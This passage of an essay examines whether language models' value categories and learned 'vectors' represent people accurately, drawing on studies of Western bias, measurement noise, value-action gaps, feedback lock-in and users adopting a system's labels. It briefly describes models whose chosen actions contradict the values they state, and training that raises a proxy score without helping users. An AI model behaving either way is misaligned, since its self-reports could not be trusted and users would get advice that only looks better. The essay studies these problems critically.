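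The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. One man rated caring for nature 6 out of 6, but the model predicted 2. He had talked about meditation and expected the model to connect this with caring for nature. Yun and colleagues could find such errors because they asked the participants, which improves on using labels taken from a theory. But both the predictions and the questionnaire used Schwartz's 19 values, so the comparison couldn't show whether these were the right categories for the people in the study.

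### Whose values are in the text?

A model would underestimate how much people value tradition if its training text came disproportionately from people who prize independence. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that language models' advice leaned towards individualism. It suggests this may be because self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts are heavily individualist. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Two other explanations it considers are that the people who rate models' answers during training come mainly from individualist cultures, and that users from those cultures reward individualist advice.

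Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust. They used the answers to place the models on a map of 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten were all in the half of the map that represents self-expression values over survival values, where English-speaking and Protestant European countries cluster.

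The exact positions were much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much each model's answer to a question changed between repeated runs and between different wordings of the instructions, and compared this with how much the models differed from one another:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

If a model's answers vary by 0.5 points between runs and 0.7 between wordings, and the models differ by 1 point, the ratio of total noise to the difference between models is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences a researcher wants to explain, which was the case for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units across the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

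The noise mainly weakens claims that one model is more Western than another. It matters less for the finding that the models all lean Western, because models that all gave similar Western answers would also have a high ratio. The cause of the lean is uncertain. Models from Chinese developers shared it, and Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the models' apparent positions depend at least as much on the survey as on the make-up of the training text.

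They also cite earlier evidence that models' opinions disproportionately reflect those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. If the training text leans the same way, a model will have learned about conservatives partly from people who disagree with them. Some of those people have read Lakoff, whose theory is more popular on the left, so the text could over-represent descriptions of conservatives as strict fathers even if conservatives' own writing gives little support for those descriptions.

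### Does the theory have to be right?

Perhaps a system can treat people well without a correct theory of their values. Most kind people have never studied moral psychology, just as most fluent speakers can't state the rules of their grammar. On this view, the system needs competence with moral concepts, such as recognising cruelty, noticing when honesty and kindness conflict, and giving sensible advice about Dale's daughter. Models already have some of this competence. In Liga and colleagues' study, they usually agreed with people about whether an act was a matter of morality, prudence or manners.

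This is a strong reply, but it removes the main reason to train a system on a theory's concepts. If competence is enough, developers can test whether the system gives good advice, and they don't need a care vector or a strict-father vector as a target.

Models that describe values well may also fail to follow them when choosing actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that six models stated with the actions they selected in scenarios from different cultures, and found substantial gaps. For example, one model rejected social power as a value in a question about health in Nigeria, then selected an action that expressed it.

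The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values in two ways, by choosing between pairs of values in the abstract and by choosing what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. When those answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

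A low correlation in that last condition suggests that many models have no fixed ranking of values for developers to find. It doesn't show that the models are incompetent, since "depends" is often the right answer to a moral question. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, and this often made its choices match the ranking less closely.

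A different reply is that people partly form their values by talking about them. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) describes someone who tells a chatbot about a difficult day at work and, by choosing and interpreting the details, works out what the day shows about him. He isn't simply reporting a value he already had. If talking does help form values, a model that learns from such talk is learning about something real.

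This is convincing for words that people apply to themselves. Someone who thinks of himself as loyal may keep a promise because of it. But "strict father" is mostly a label that observers apply to conservatives, and a description can't help constitute the values of people who have never heard it. People also reject descriptions that don't fit. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI system rewrote 28 people's descriptions of themselves in a more positive light. The participants' ratings of how well the text matched their current selves fell by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale, and they toned down wording that was too assertive or too cheerful.

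The remaining reply is that, because people can object in this way, feedback will correct whatever categories a model inherits. Feedback can do this if people have a way to express the correction. But if Dale can only choose between confiscating his daughter's phone and grounding her, he will pick the milder punishment, and the system will record a preference about punishments.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) took some care over this problem. The researchers asked about 200 people in each of five countries to evaluate chatbot responses that varied along four dimensions of value, chosen from existing literature such as the World Values Survey. Participants who liked none of the responses could describe a better one, and everyone wrote their own preferred responses to four more prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they may still have missed dimensions that appeared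 in neither the chatbot responses nor the participants' answers. Open answers are the most useful part of such a design, because they let someone like Dale ask for something the theory didn't anticipate.

### When users learn the theory from the system

Feedback works less well if the system changes the people who give it. Suppose an assistant tells millions of users that their politics reflect a strict-father ideal. Some of them may start to describe themselves that way, and researchers would then find more evidence for Lakoff's theory in a model trained on their later writing. Developers could easily mistake this effect, called performativity, for confirmation of the theory.

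One participant in Yun and colleagues' study had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2, treating the subject's absence from his chats as indifference. The model's fluent explanation was enough to make him doubt his own answer. After reading it, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

Some users of AI companions interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) described a gradual shift in how they saw themselves. One said that talking to the companion gave them a greater sense of "this is how I identify". We can't tell from these reports how much of the change the companion caused, since people also change by keeping a diary or talking to friends.

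Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what could happen across a whole population. Users tell an AI system what they believe, the system combines their beliefs and passes the result back, and users treat it as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions. They become more confident, the system learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle repeats. In the model, the group fails to settle on the truth if:

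number of users × system's trust in each user × each user's trust in the system > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much credence as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so errors lock in. With a trust of 0.05, the product falls to 0.25 and the group finds the truth. The condition for lock-in is easy to meet with many users, though Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust the average belief of millions less than they trust a few friends.

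They looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over a year. By their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. But over the whole year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

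Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it concerns a broader effect, since users could raise a narrower range of subjects without adopting any theory's categories. None of these studies tested whether people pick up a theory from a chatbot, or whether their later writing makes the theory look better supported. The risk is plausible, but some people edited their rewritten self-descriptions, which suggests that it has limits.

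### Checks before training

Suppose a developer has found a "care" vector and wants to train an assistant to give answers that score higher on it. Controls such as rival categories and scrambled labels can show whether the vector is specific to care, but using it as a training target requires further checks.

The developer could start with texts in which what people say conflicts with what they do. In one story, a man constantly talks about how much he cares for his mother but never visits her. In another, a woman never talks about caring for her mother but drives three hours every weekend to cook for her. If the man scores higher, the vector tracks talk about care, and training on it would probably produce an assistant that sounds caring.

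The next check is against people's considered choices, collected without using the theory's categories. Users could bring real problems, compare several kinds of advice or write their own, and say a month later whether the advice helped. The developer should report results separately for the people whom the theory is most likely to misread, such as nurturant conservatives, because a good average can hide poor results for them. The results should also stay similar when the wording changes, because a change of tone moved models far on the map of countries.

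A vector that passes may still be a poor training target. Training rewards anything that raises the score, including features that only happened to accompany care in the original texts, such as a gentle tone. The developer should train a small version first and compare the vector's score with users' later judgments. If the score doubles but users find the advice no more helpful, the training has improved only the measurement. Comparing this version with a second one trained only on users' judgments would show whether the theory's concept adds anything.

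After release, the developer could keep the theory's terms out of the assistant's answers to a randomly chosen group of users. If only the other users increasingly describe themselves in those terms, the assistant is teaching them the theory, and the developer should exclude their writing from any later test of whether the theory is true.
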